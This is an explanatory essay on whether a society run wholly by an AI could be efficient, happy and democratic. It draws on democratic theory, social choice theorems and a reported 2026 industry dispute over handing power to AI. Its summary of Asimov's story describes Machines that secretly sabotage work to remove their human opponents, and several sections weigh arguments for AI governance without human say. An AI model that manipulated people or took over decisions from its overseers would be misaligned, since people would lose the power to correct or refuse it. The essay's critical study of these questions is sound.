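# Whether an AI-run society could be efficient, happy and democratic

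## The question and the terms it turns on

Democracy is government in which the people who live under the laws have the final say over them. Its defenders have usually argued that democracies govern better than their rivals, because voters can remove a leader who robs or starves them. They have usually also argued that people have a right to govern themselves, whether or not they do it well. Unelected rulers have seldom governed well for long, so few people have had to decide which argument matters more to them, but they would have to if an AI made public decisions better than any parliament could.

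### The managed society

The *managed society* is an imagined case in which an AI makes all public decisions and carries them out. It sets income tax rates and adjusts them every quarter. It decides which streets get six-storey housing, how much a landlord may charge, and whether a regional hospital spends its next ten million on a dialysis unit or on midwives. Little is wasted, and permits arrive on time. In surveys, most people sincerely rate their lives 8 or 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. They work, marry, worship and publish more or less as they like. Anyone can send the AI a complaint, which it treats as one more piece of information. Nobody votes, because there is no office to fill and no bill to pass or reject.

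This scenario assumes that no clique secretly directs the AI, that the AI is neither cruel nor corrupt, and that it makes fewer mistakes than elected governments do. These assumptions may be unrealistic, but they ensure that whatever still seems wrong with the managed society is not a matter of bad administration. The remaining questions are whether the managed society is a democracy and, if it isn't, what its contented inhabitants lack. Anyone who thinks they lack nothing has no reason to refuse such a society except doubts about the technology.

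In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian translation of a New York Times analysis, Ezra Klein imagines a similar bargain for Americans. Pressing a red button would make China the dominant power, far ahead in science and industry. Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and drugs that regulate their moods, but they could never take back control. Klein writes that technological visionaries imagine a more extreme version of this world, with AI in China's role. Making the ruler a foreign state makes the loss of control easy to feel, but it also introduces national rivalry, which is absent from the managed society. The description of the managed society also leaves open, for now, whether people could reverse the arrangement.

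Isaac Asimov explored much of this question in his 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". Each of the world's four regions relies on a Machine, a vast calculating brain that plans the economy so well that war and unemployment have disappeared. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, worries about small faults, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that has fallen behind schedule. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing these faults on purpose, to ease their opponents out of influential jobs with as little harm to anyone as possible. Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say over its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic and social forces that nobody understood had always determined that future.

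Her reply has some force, because if citizens of ordinary democracies control very little, the managed society takes less from them than it appears to. But people who live through a slump can at least elect a government that promises to end it, and sometimes the government succeeds. In Asimov's world, the Machines quietly remove from influence the people who would try.

### Democracy, legitimacy and two kinds of value

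As a working definition, a society is a democracy when its adult members, as equals, have the final say over the rules they live under and over who makes them, and can use that say in practice. This allows for delegation. In most democracies, for example, a central bank sets interest rates under a law that an elected parliament wrote and can rewrite. The managed society has no such parliament, so by this definition it is not a democracy.

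Democracy seems to require more than policy that tracks what people want. If that were enough, the managed society might count as a democracy, since it is certainly government *for* the people, in Abraham Lincoln's phrase. But so would the rule of a king who read opinion polls carefully, and it seems better to call him a good king than a democratic ruler. The case is harder if the inhabitants once voted to install the AI. The system would then have a democratic origin, but their grandchildren, who never voted on anything, would still have no say.

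*Legitimacy* here means a ruler's moral right to make and enforce decisions, which is different from being good at making them. A stranger with excellent financial judgement has no right to run your bank account, even if you would end up richer. Political scientists often use the same word to mean that people in fact accept their ruler. Most people in the managed society probably do accept their ruler, but whether that ruler has a moral right to rule is part of the dispute.

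Something has *instrumental value* when it is valuable because of what it brings about, and *non-instrumental value* when it is valuable apart from that. Medicine is a clear case of instrumental value, while most people think friendship has some value of both kinds. Much of the familiar case for democracy is instrumental. Elections restrain the powerful and inform governments about what people need. In the managed society the AI already secures those benefits, so they give no reason to bring elections back. A democrat might still argue that *democratic self-authorship* (people jointly making the rules they live under, so that the rules can count as their own) has non-instrumental value. Or the democrat might argue that it brings about good things that no ruler can deliver on people's behalf, such as the satisfaction of having had a say. Experiments can test this second argument, which is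 still instrumental, but they cannot settle the first.

"Freedom" also has three meanings here. Freedom from interference means that nobody stops you from doing what you want. The inhabitants of the managed society have plenty of it, and Isaiah Berlin accepted in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" that an autocrat could leave his subjects a wide area of personal liberty. Freedom from *domination* means that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will, whether or not they use it. It is much less clear whether people under a kind AI ruler would have that. Self-government means taking part with others in making the rules that bind you, and nobody in the managed society does. People can have one of these freedoms without the others. For example, a tourist in a well-run foreign city meets little interference but has no say in how the city works, while a citizen who votes against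 a new tax and loses has had a say but must still pay it.

### Carrying out, advising and governing

Hardly anyone objects to all public use of AI, so it matters what job the AI has. In the income tax example, an AI that carries out tasks works out each household's bill under rates that parliament has set. An AI that advises tells parliament which rates would raise the money with the least harm, and parliament can ignore the advice. An AI that governs sets the rates itself. *Handover* means giving AI systems that serve human interests this power to govern. The older term *algocracy* is broader and covers any rule in which algorithms make or strongly constrain public decisions, including a benefits office whose clerks cannot override the software. Both resemble *epistocracy*, rule by those who know more, except that those who know more are not people.

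*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decision-making and points out that either can happen without the other. For example, if ministers still sign every order but sign whatever the AI recommends because nobody can check its reasoning, they have handed off trust while keeping decision-making. In a reply under the post, a co-author explains that the distinction is partly meant to answer people who say there is nothing to worry about as long as humans make all the important decisions.

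Humans can also stay involved when they no longer make the decisions. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes a future in which AIs are the "users" and humans the "assistants". People answer the AIs' phone calls, comment on their documents and tell them what humans value, and the AIs try to decide accordingly. Everyone could be busy, well informed and often consulted, and still have no power to refuse anything. The power to refuse is a better test of who governs than involvement.

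### The dispute of late 2026

This was an academic topic until the autumn of 2026, when people who run AI companies began to argue publicly about handover.

On 22 October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball later adapted the lecture into an essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which he presents as his own view and not the company's. The essay explains how humans could lose control without anyone choosing that outcome. It considers a company whose AI systems do the research,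 negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital, all better than human competitors who use AI themselves. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing it. Once this happens across the economy, people have lost control of it through competition, and they may lose their political power too.

Ball rejects that outcome and thinks believers in it have misjudged the pace. He argues that if they had been given a description of today's AI systems five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is a fair point about timing, but it does not show that the mechanism he describes will never operate. He concedes that if autonomous companies start to outcompete human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

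The word "handoverism" spread in November. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, uses it for the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most people would have consented to it. As evidence of how common the view is, she reports a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory, who called permanent rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but better than everyone dying. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote this, so she gives an impression of the people around her and does not measure how many hold the view.

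The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a version of this view under his own name, so the evidence that people hold it doesn't depend on anonymous informants. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI once the systems are aligned (meaning they reliably have the values their makers intend), coherent and well tested.

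The views of people inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are much less certain. On 25 November the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a common view there that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the sources described a consensus among some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. A company spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei has consistently argued for human oversight and that Anthropic trains Claude to preserve human control.

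Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reprinted, and called the charge absurd. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts they are right, but argues that even if they were, a society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. He says this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. In the terms set out above, he is claiming that self-determination has non-instrumental value, and that this value outweighs any gain in results. If he is right, the managed society is unacceptable however well it works. But he does not explain in the post why self-determination should matter that much.

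He also separated governing from the automation of tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. This distinction bears on two older remarks cited in AFP's report for The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In February Amodei had told The New York Times that where lives and safety are at stake "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Late in 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. The first remark may well concern tasks, and the second is a prediction, not a wish. Both are in tension with his denial but don't refute it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, compared the post with Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest he found to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which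 was not Amodei speaking.

Rival executives had already taken positions in their own names. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in November that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". If curing cancer means that people lose all control and voice, he said, that is "a terrible sales pitch". Taken literally, his remark is about what the public will accept rather than what it ought to have. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI" and that the technology should give all humans greater agency. In the same post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside an intelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He thinks a good outcome is possible, but only if the whole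 industry leaves its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he does not say whether Meta is on that path.

These men lead competing companies, and Anthropic had gone public only a week before Amodei's post, so some of what they said was surely meant to promote their companies. Amodei made a similar charge against his rivals, accusing them of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

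Critics have made a similar complaint about all of them. Mowshowitz sums up the industry's position as "The Plan is No Plan". He says most of the companies know that people do not want handover, and they talk about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the rest. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a student's review in The Harvard Salient, objects that Ball's lecture contains plenty of restrictions but little explanation of what human primacy would be good for.

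The most specific criticism is aimed at Amodei. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, observes that nobody voted on whether to build the technology, and that a legitimate democratic process would have started with that question. Lovely also sees a timing problem: in September Amodei told CBS that some kind of joint oversight by elected governments might be the right direction but would take years, while he has written that AI powerful enough to need it could arrive as soon as 2027. And when Amodei discussed letting representative governments contribute to the document of principles that guides Claude, he added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." Although he was talking about one company's document and not about how to run a country, he was still using efficiency as a reason to delay giving the public a say.

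## The argument that only results matter

If a slow legislature is a reason to delay giving the public a say, a fast and accurate AI might be a reason never to give it one. *Instrumentalists* about democracy find this hard to rule out because they think a country should have whichever system of government produces the best results, and that nothing else counts in a system's favour.

Richard Arneson, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, is an instrumentalist who supports democracy. He argued in *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004) that people have a moral right to political power only to the extent that their having it leads to the best consequences overall. He thinks citizens of modern states who claim an equal say just for having been born make the same mistake as nobles who thought they deserved power by birth.

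### From results to rule by AI

Applied to the managed society, the argument runs as follows:

1. To vote is to exercise power over other people, as well as over oneself.
2. Nobody has a basic right to power over other people, so every share of it needs a justification.
3. Only results can justify it. People should have a share of power when, and only when, their having it leads to better results than the alternatives, judged impartially.
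4. In the managed society, giving the AI all the power leads to better results than any alternative.
5. Therefore the AI should have all the power, and the inhabitants have no right to a vote.

The first three premises come from Arneson and from Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy. Premise 4 just describes the imagined case.

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) points out that in an electorate of n people, each voter holds 1/n of the power to tax you or put you in prison. He thinks even that small share entitles you to ask what gives each voter this power over you. He compares voters to jurors who ignore the trial and convict anyway, or who convict a man because he is a Muslim. No government should enforce such a verdict, even if the man is guilty. Brennan concludes that when others force a momentous decision on you, you have a right to have competent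 people make it competently, and he thinks universal suffrage violates this right.

Brennan's principle is about how people reach a decision, so it isn't quite the view that only results matter. In one of his examples, a physician consults a witch doctor, who finds the name of a drug in a bowl of alphabet soup. The physician has acted wrongly even if it is the right drug. But Brennan's explanation is partly that the method exposes the patient to undue risk, which is a point about likely results. His later book *Against Democracy* is more straightforwardly instrumentalist. According to a summary of the book from the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics, it argues that people should judge democracy by its results and that nobody has a fundamental right to any share of power. Brennan also compares democracy to a hammer, and the Libertarian Institute's *Hobbits and Hooligans*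 quotes him as writing, "If we can find a better hammer, we should use it".

Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which has different versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* credits Arneson with the argument that you may exercise power over someone only to protect that person's own interests or rights. In his 2004 essay, he instead requires the best consequences overall. Suppose the AI closes a village clinic and uses the money to save more lives in a city. The villagers may have a complaint if the AI must justify its power over them by protecting their own interests, but not if only the overall total matters.

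Good results also don't have to mean happiness. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, allows that they could include fair shares of resources, or even people relating to one another as equals. This makes instrumentalism harder to refute, because an instrumentalist can add whatever the managed society seems to lack to the list of results. But if self-government is on the list, the managed society does badly on that result, and premise 4 is no longer true by stipulation. Instrumentalists who leave it off need to explain why.

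Arneson does not accept premise 4 for any existing country. He supports democracy because of its results and says he isn't making a case for replacing it. He also denies that experts have a right to rule. Expert government might give a country better laws but make its people less public-spirited, so that their lives went worse overall. In that case the experts should not govern, and the same would apply to an AI.

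### The state as a service provider

In 2026 Scott Alexander gave a version of this argument for AI in particular. He starts from what he regards as the liberal view that the state exists to help individuals achieve their goals. It provides public order, coordination and redistribution, much as a company provides broadband, and presidents are supposed to be public servants. People are content to automate other services. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than humans do, cities would eventually use robots, and he thinks software should likewise replace legislators if it does their job better. Alexander suspects that people who resist this conclusion are nationalists at heart, who want someone of their own kind in charge.

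But the robots are servants that only carry out tasks, while the council still decides how often they come and what residents pay. An AI that replaced the legislators would govern, so it would be a servant nobody could give orders to. Alexander could reply that a servant need not take orders. For example, a trustee manages a child's inheritance for the child's benefit and may rightly ignore the child's instructions. But adults usually resent being treated this way.

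People don't have to be nationalists to resent losing a say in who governs them. Members of a housing co-operative elect the committee that sets their service charge. Many of them would object if a property company took over, even if it charged less and whatever the nationality of its managers. An instrumentalist will call this sentimental, because the co-operative is just a more expensive way to get the same repairs done. Alexander's comparison of the state to a service provider cannot settle the disagreement, because anyone who makes it has already assumed that only what the state delivers matters.

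The harm done by bad government is a better argument for his side. Alexander thinks that better politicians would have saved many lives and lifted many people out of poverty, and that we should mourn those losses. If AI rule would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, people who prefer elections should explain why the vote is worth that many lives.

### What voting does for results

Voting can improve results by bringing in information, by giving rulers a reason to behave well and by letting people correct mistakes. A capable and well-meaning AI would make some of this unnecessary.

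The philosopher John Dewey argued that even experts who know best how to solve a problem need ordinary people to tell them where the problems are. But a vote conveys very little information, since it is one mark on a ballot every few years, covering everything from hospital waiting times to foreign policy. An AI that read every complaint and ran a weekly survey would learn far more, though it might learn less over time. Advocates of democracy have long argued that people think more carefully about politics when their opinions make a difference. In an AI-run society, their opinions would make only as much difference as the AI decided they should, so people might stop bothering to form opinions worth collecting.

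Elections also give rulers a reason to look after the people they govern. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, since politicians there have a reason to respond when poor people go hungry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. A review of *Against Democracy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the Soviet Communist Party and the propertied classes who monopolised the vote in nineteenth-century Europe both claimed to know people's true interests, but neglected or repressed the people they excluded. The reviewer admits that the European evidence is unclear, because those societies were at an earlier stage of development.

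An AI that already cares about everyone doesn't need the discipline of elections. The historical record is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have built such a ruler, but it doesn't show that elections would improve one that really existed.

Even a well-meaning ruler makes mistakes and may not notice them. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions a year, gets 950 right, and voters can strike down any of them. If voters reject 60% of the bad decisions and 10% of the good ones, they block 30 mistakes and 95 good decisions. The veto then improves results only if the average mistake does more than about three times as much harm as blocking a good decision. That could easily be true of wars but is probably false of bus timetables. So even if only results matter, there may still be a case for letting people review a few momentous decisions when the AI is right more often than they are.

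### Whether a crowd could beat the AI

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 suggests that a large enough crowd of mediocre voters could outperform an excellent expert. Voters may therefore be more competent as a group than they have looked so far.

The *jury theorem* applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that each voter is more likely than not to identify the correct option and votes sincerely. He also assumed that votes are statistically independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows.

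Three voters are enough to show why. If each is right 55% of the time, all three are right with a probability of 0.55³, or about 17%. Exactly two are right with a probability of 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41%. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the general formula is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

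where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The table gives the results for p = 0.55, next to an AI that is right 95% of the time.

| Who decides | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|
| One voter | 55% |
| Majority of 3 independent voters | 57% |
| Majority of 101 independent voters | 84% |
| The AI | 95% |
| Majority of 1,001 independent voters | 99.9% |

About 270 independent voters would match the AI, and a small town would beat it comfortably. But the same arithmetic works in reverse when voters are slightly worse than a coin toss. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 is right less than once in a thousand decisions. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a figure of 99.97% for 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. The formula gives about 97.7%, which is still more than the AI manages.)

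Real voters, however, are not independent. They watch the same programmes, belong to the same parties and try to persuade each other. Suppose the 1,001 voters fall into 11 equal blocks of 91, and everyone in a block copies the same commentator. Each commentator is right 55% of the time, independently of the others. Each voter is still right 55% of the time, but there are effectively only 11 votes, so the majority is right about 63% of the time, however many people each block contains. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) thinks there are "fatal obstacles" to applying the theorem to democracy at all. Its defenders have tried to prove versions with assumptions that real electorates could satisfy more easily.

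Correlated errors are a problem for the AI as well. If a thousand copies of one system voted on each decision, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so the majority would be hardly more accurate than a single copy. If voters all asked that system for advice and followed it, they too would be wrong 5% of the time, and they would have no chance of catching its mistakes.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore offers a different argument for the crowd, based on differences in how people think rather than on large numbers. She draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that under certain conditions a random group of fairly able problem-solvers does better than a group of the very best ones. The best tend to approach a problem in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same place, while someone in a more varied group can often see a way forward. Landemore infers that a democracy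 can expect to make better decisions than a panel of experts. For example, a city council made up entirely of traffic engineers might widen a road to ease traffic without realizing that parents drive their children to school because the crossing is dangerous.

Critics dispute both the theorem and her use of it. Even if she is right about experts, the argument may not extend to an AI. Hong and Page assumed that no single problem-solver always finds the best answer, but an AI might come close to doing so on many problems. It might also be able to imitate many different approaches by itself. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that Landemore's argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind, and that nobody has worked out whether it covers one quite unlike ours. If the argument does cover such a mind, it supports letting people contribute to decisions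 more clearly than giving them the final say. For example, the AI could listen to the parents and still decide about the crossing itself.

### Estlund's question

Defenders of democracy could once say that nobody is wise enough to rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of guardians has ever shown the knowledge and virtue that ruling would require. Rost points out that an AI might have the knowledge, so it is worth having an objection to AI rule that would still hold if it did.

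In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others. But he denies that these people should therefore rule, an inference he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

A cardiologist knows more about your heart than you do, but her right to operate on it comes mainly from your consent. Most people never consented to their government, so governments need some other basis for their authority. Estlund thinks this basis must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He excludes the views of people who are crazy or vicious, or who believe their race should rule others, but he doesn't exclude views merely for being wrong. Estlund says that even if the pope knows God's will, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists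 on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that the pope knows it. Some reasonable people in the managed society may likewise doubt that the AI knows best, and on Estlund's view their doubt can defeat its claim to rule even if they are mistaken.

He still thinks results matter. If democracy were valuable only for being fair, a coin toss would do as well as an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it's wrong, because trials are generally good at finding the truth. A vigilante who punishes an acquitted man acts wrongly even if the man was guilty. He thinks democracy has authority because it does better than chance and better than any other system that all reasonable people could accept. He concedes that a more accurate system might exist, so his defence of democracy, unlike one based on the jury theorem, does not fail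 just because an AI gets more decisions right.

The economist Bryan Caplan debated this with Estlund in the online magazine Cato Unbound in 2006. In *On Bosses*, Estlund agreed that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's appeal to what is generally acceptable came close to a circular defence of democracy. The defence would be circular if Estlund counted only democrats as reasonable. He doesn't, but he leaves open what else might disqualify a point of view. This matters because, if Brennan's objection to letting ignorant people vote is reasonable, universal suffrage seems to fail Estlund's test as well. Brennan himself accepts that epistocracy seems to fail it, but argues that epistocracy is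 still less unjust than democracy.

An instrumentalist can also argue that an AI would pass the test more easily than human experts. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund's argument, maintains that it does not block every form of rule by those who know more. If an AI had published forecasts for thirty years, and had nearly always been right about how many lives a dialysis unit or a team of midwives would save, it might be unreasonable to doubt its next forecast. But no forecast could show whether a year of life for a 75-year-old should count as much as a year for a newborn. Arneson sees a similar difficulty for epistocracy, because nobody knows how to construct a neutral test of moral competence, and people who are good at achieving their goals can achieve bad ones.

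Arneson does, however, suggest what could connect expertise with authority. In one example, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers have lifeguard training. Everyone has a duty to help, and the only effective way to help is to do what the lifeguards say, so everyone has a duty to obey them, whether or not they have any special right to rule. In another example, five climbers are stuck on a mountain, roped together, and two who have never climbed before demand an equal vote on the route. Arneson sides with the three who know what they are doing. In reply to the objection that this is just an emergency, he imagines a mountain so tall that the climbers spend their whole lives coming down it.

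These examples are persuasive partly because everyone in each one wants the same thing. The sunbathers want to save the refugees, and the climbers want to get down alive. If two of the climbers instead wanted to cross the ridge to visit a monastery, experience with ropes would help the party choose the safest crossing, but not decide whether to go. Much of politics is about that kind of disagreement, and someone has to decide what counts as a good result before anyone can say that an AI governs well.

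### Being the cleverest

Dean Ball raised a different objection in his Harvard lecture. He argued that the right to follow your own path does not depend on being the cleverest or wisest person around. He doesn't lose his standing as a citizen because his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why he should lose it because a machine is more intelligent.

Brennan can answer part of this by distinguishing power over yourself from power over others. The managed society leaves people plenty of power to follow their own path, but a vote also gives them power over their neighbours. Ball also argues for human primacy on the basis of the past, because human beings rose from humble origins, discovered morality and law, and built a civilisation. Arneson could reply that this is another claim to power by inheritance, no better than a nobleman's. The comparison is a little unfair, since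 nobles wanted more power than their neighbours and Ball's citizens want the same amount. This difference suggests equality as a separate basis for democracy.

Ball's remark about the neighbour is harder for instrumentalists to answer. Democracies give a professor of economics and her laziest student one vote each, and most people think that is right. John Stuart Mill disagreed and proposed extra votes for the educated. Brennan would take the vote away from people who can't demonstrate competence. Both apply instrumentalism consistently. Instrumentalists who want to keep equal votes usually say that people would never agree on who is wise, and that any test would favour some social groups. If those are the only reasons for equal votes, they would not apply to an AI whose superiority nobody could reasonably dispute. But if people would still be entitled to equal votes even with a perfect test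 of political wisdom, then Ball is right about standing, and a cleverer AI would not weaken their claim.

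## Choosing what "efficient" and "happy" mean

The argument that only results matter depends on our being able to tell which results are better. Little is wasted in the managed society and most people are happy, but that doesn't settle whether its results are better, because people disagree about what efficiency and happiness require. They often disagree about whose interests should take priority. If an AI's makers told it only to make a society efficient and happy, they would therefore leave out most of the instructions it needs.

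### What efficiency leaves open

What counts as waste depends on what you want. An empty field at the edge of a city is a waste of land to someone who needs a flat, but not to someone who walks a dog there. Economists often avoid this problem by using *Pareto efficiency*, which takes people's preferences as given. An arrangement is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

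Suppose the AI has £100 million to divide between the northern and southern districts of a city, and each district cares only about its own share. Giving each district £50 million is Pareto efficient, because neither can get more unless the other gets less. The same is true of giving the north £90 million and the south £10 million, or giving the north everything. If each district gets £45 million and the other £10 million is lost to paperwork, the result is inefficient, because either district could have had the lost money. Most people would still think this fairer than giving the north everything.

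Every split that spends all the money is Pareto efficient, so the standard gives no reason to prefer one to another. An AI could therefore eliminate all waste in this sense and run either a very equal society or a very unequal one. When a change helps some people and harms nobody, we can tell it is an improvement without a vote, but few policies meet that condition. Even issuing permits in a day instead of a month would hurt consultants who are paid to chase slow permits and neighbours who don't want an extension built.

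### Lewd, Prude and the book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen proved that even Pareto efficiency can conflict with people's right to decide their own affairs. Pareto efficiency seems a safe minimum because it only rules out choosing an arrangement when everyone prefers another available one.

His example involves two men, usually called Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would prefer to make Prude read it. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

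| Option | Lewd's ranking | Prude's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads the book | 1st | 2nd |
| Lewd reads the book | 2nd | 3rd |
| Nobody reads the book | 3rd | 1st |

Suppose an AI has to rank these options for society, and each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book.

1. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
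2. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business. He would rather not, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. It follows that "Lewd reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
4. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so Pareto efficiency requires the opposite ranking.

Whatever the AI chooses, it violates one of these standards. If it makes Prude read the book, it overrides his right to refuse. If it gets rid of the book, it overrides Lewd's right to read it. If it gives the book to Lewd, both men would have preferred that Prude read it. Sen's theorem shows more generally that no method of ranking options for society can work for every possible set of preferences, avoid cycles (A above B, B above C, C above A), follow unanimous preferences, and also give at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

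This affects the managed society because it is described as both wasting little and letting people worship and publish more or less as they like. Where these conflict, somebody must have decided which takes priority.

### Ways out of Sen's paradox

The paradox arises only when people have preferences about each other's private lives. If Lewd and Prude each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and neither would object. Sen thought that liberty might depend less on rules for combining preferences than on people learning to respect each other's choices. But the AI would have to govern people who haven't all learned to do that. It could ignore meddlesome preferences, but it would need a way to identify them. A complaint about a neighbour's bonfire smoke seems legitimate and one about his taste in novels doesn't, but complaints about his loud prayers or his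 unvaccinated children are harder to classify.

Another possible solution is to let people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would be happier with this bargain than if Lewd read it. But Prude would still rather not read it, so he has a reason to break his promise. Someone would have to check that he finishes the book, and a government that supervised people's reading would intrude on the freedom these rights are meant to protect.

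Critics have also objected to Sen's definition of a right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites several of them. On one alternative view, Lewd's right to read is control over what he does, and implies nothing about how society should rank the outcomes. This avoids the contradiction, because nobody has to produce a ranking. But if both men use their rights without bargaining, Lewd reads the book and the result is still inefficient.

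The remaining option is to give up the rule that unanimous preferences always win. There are reasons to do this apart from Sen's case. The encyclopedia describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. They agree only because at least one of them is mistaken, so a government has little reason to defer to them. In Sen's case, neither man is wrong about the facts, so letting Lewd read the book means deciding that his freedom matters more than giving both men what they would prefer.

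Many liberals think that is the right decision, but it is a decision about values. Defining freedom as the absence of domination wouldn't remove the need to make it. The philosopher Christian List argued in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) that this kind of freedom leads to a version of the same paradox.

### Measuring happiness

The AI might do better to aim at happiness directly. Researchers usually measure it by asking people. In the General Social Survey, run in the United States since 1972, people say whether they are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy", and in other surveys they rate their satisfaction with life on a numerical scale. Researchers can also contact people at random moments during the day and ask how they feel right then.

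These methods can favour different policies. A mother with a newborn might be tired and irritable most times a researcher calls, yet still rate her life 9 out of 10. An AI that maximised good moments might give her a night nurse, while one that maximised life satisfaction might conclude that she was already doing very well. Someone has to decide which of these counts as happiness, or how much weight to give each, before an AI can make people happy.

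Two people who both rate their happiness as 7 may not be equally happy. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes how economists came to use "utility" to mean preferences instead of happiness, and effectively gave up comparing people's feelings until interest returned in the 1970s. If happiness is a feeling that only the person who has it can observe, comparisons are difficult to justify. They are easier to justify if well-being means having things like health and an income, but then somebody has to decide which things count.

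### Adding it up

An AI could avoid comparing people's happiness by using only their rankings of the options. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets five reasonable conditions. The conditions are that the method accepts any rankings, produces a consistent order, follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options without regard to how people rank the others, and does not simply copy one person's ranking. Arrow's result no longer applies if we can compare how well off different people are, but then several methods meet his conditions, and they recommend different policies.

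Suppose a society has three groups of equal size, everyone within a group gives their life the same rating, and a rating of 7 means the same thing to everyone. The AI can adopt one of three budgets.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Sum of square roots | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 7.00 | 1 |
| Budget B | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 7.24 | 4 |
| Budget C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 6.71 | 5 |

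A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, chooses Budget A. Someone who cares only about the worst-off people chooses Budget C. (John Rawls defended a similar rule, but for goods such as income rather than happiness.) Budget B is best when measured by square roots, which represent *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more the worse off a person is. With square roots, raising someone from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone from 4 to 9.

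Even if the AI predicted every score in the table correctly, those predictions would not determine which budget it should adopt. Under Budget A, a third of the population is miserable, but the budget still fits the description of the managed society because most people rate their lives 8 or 9.

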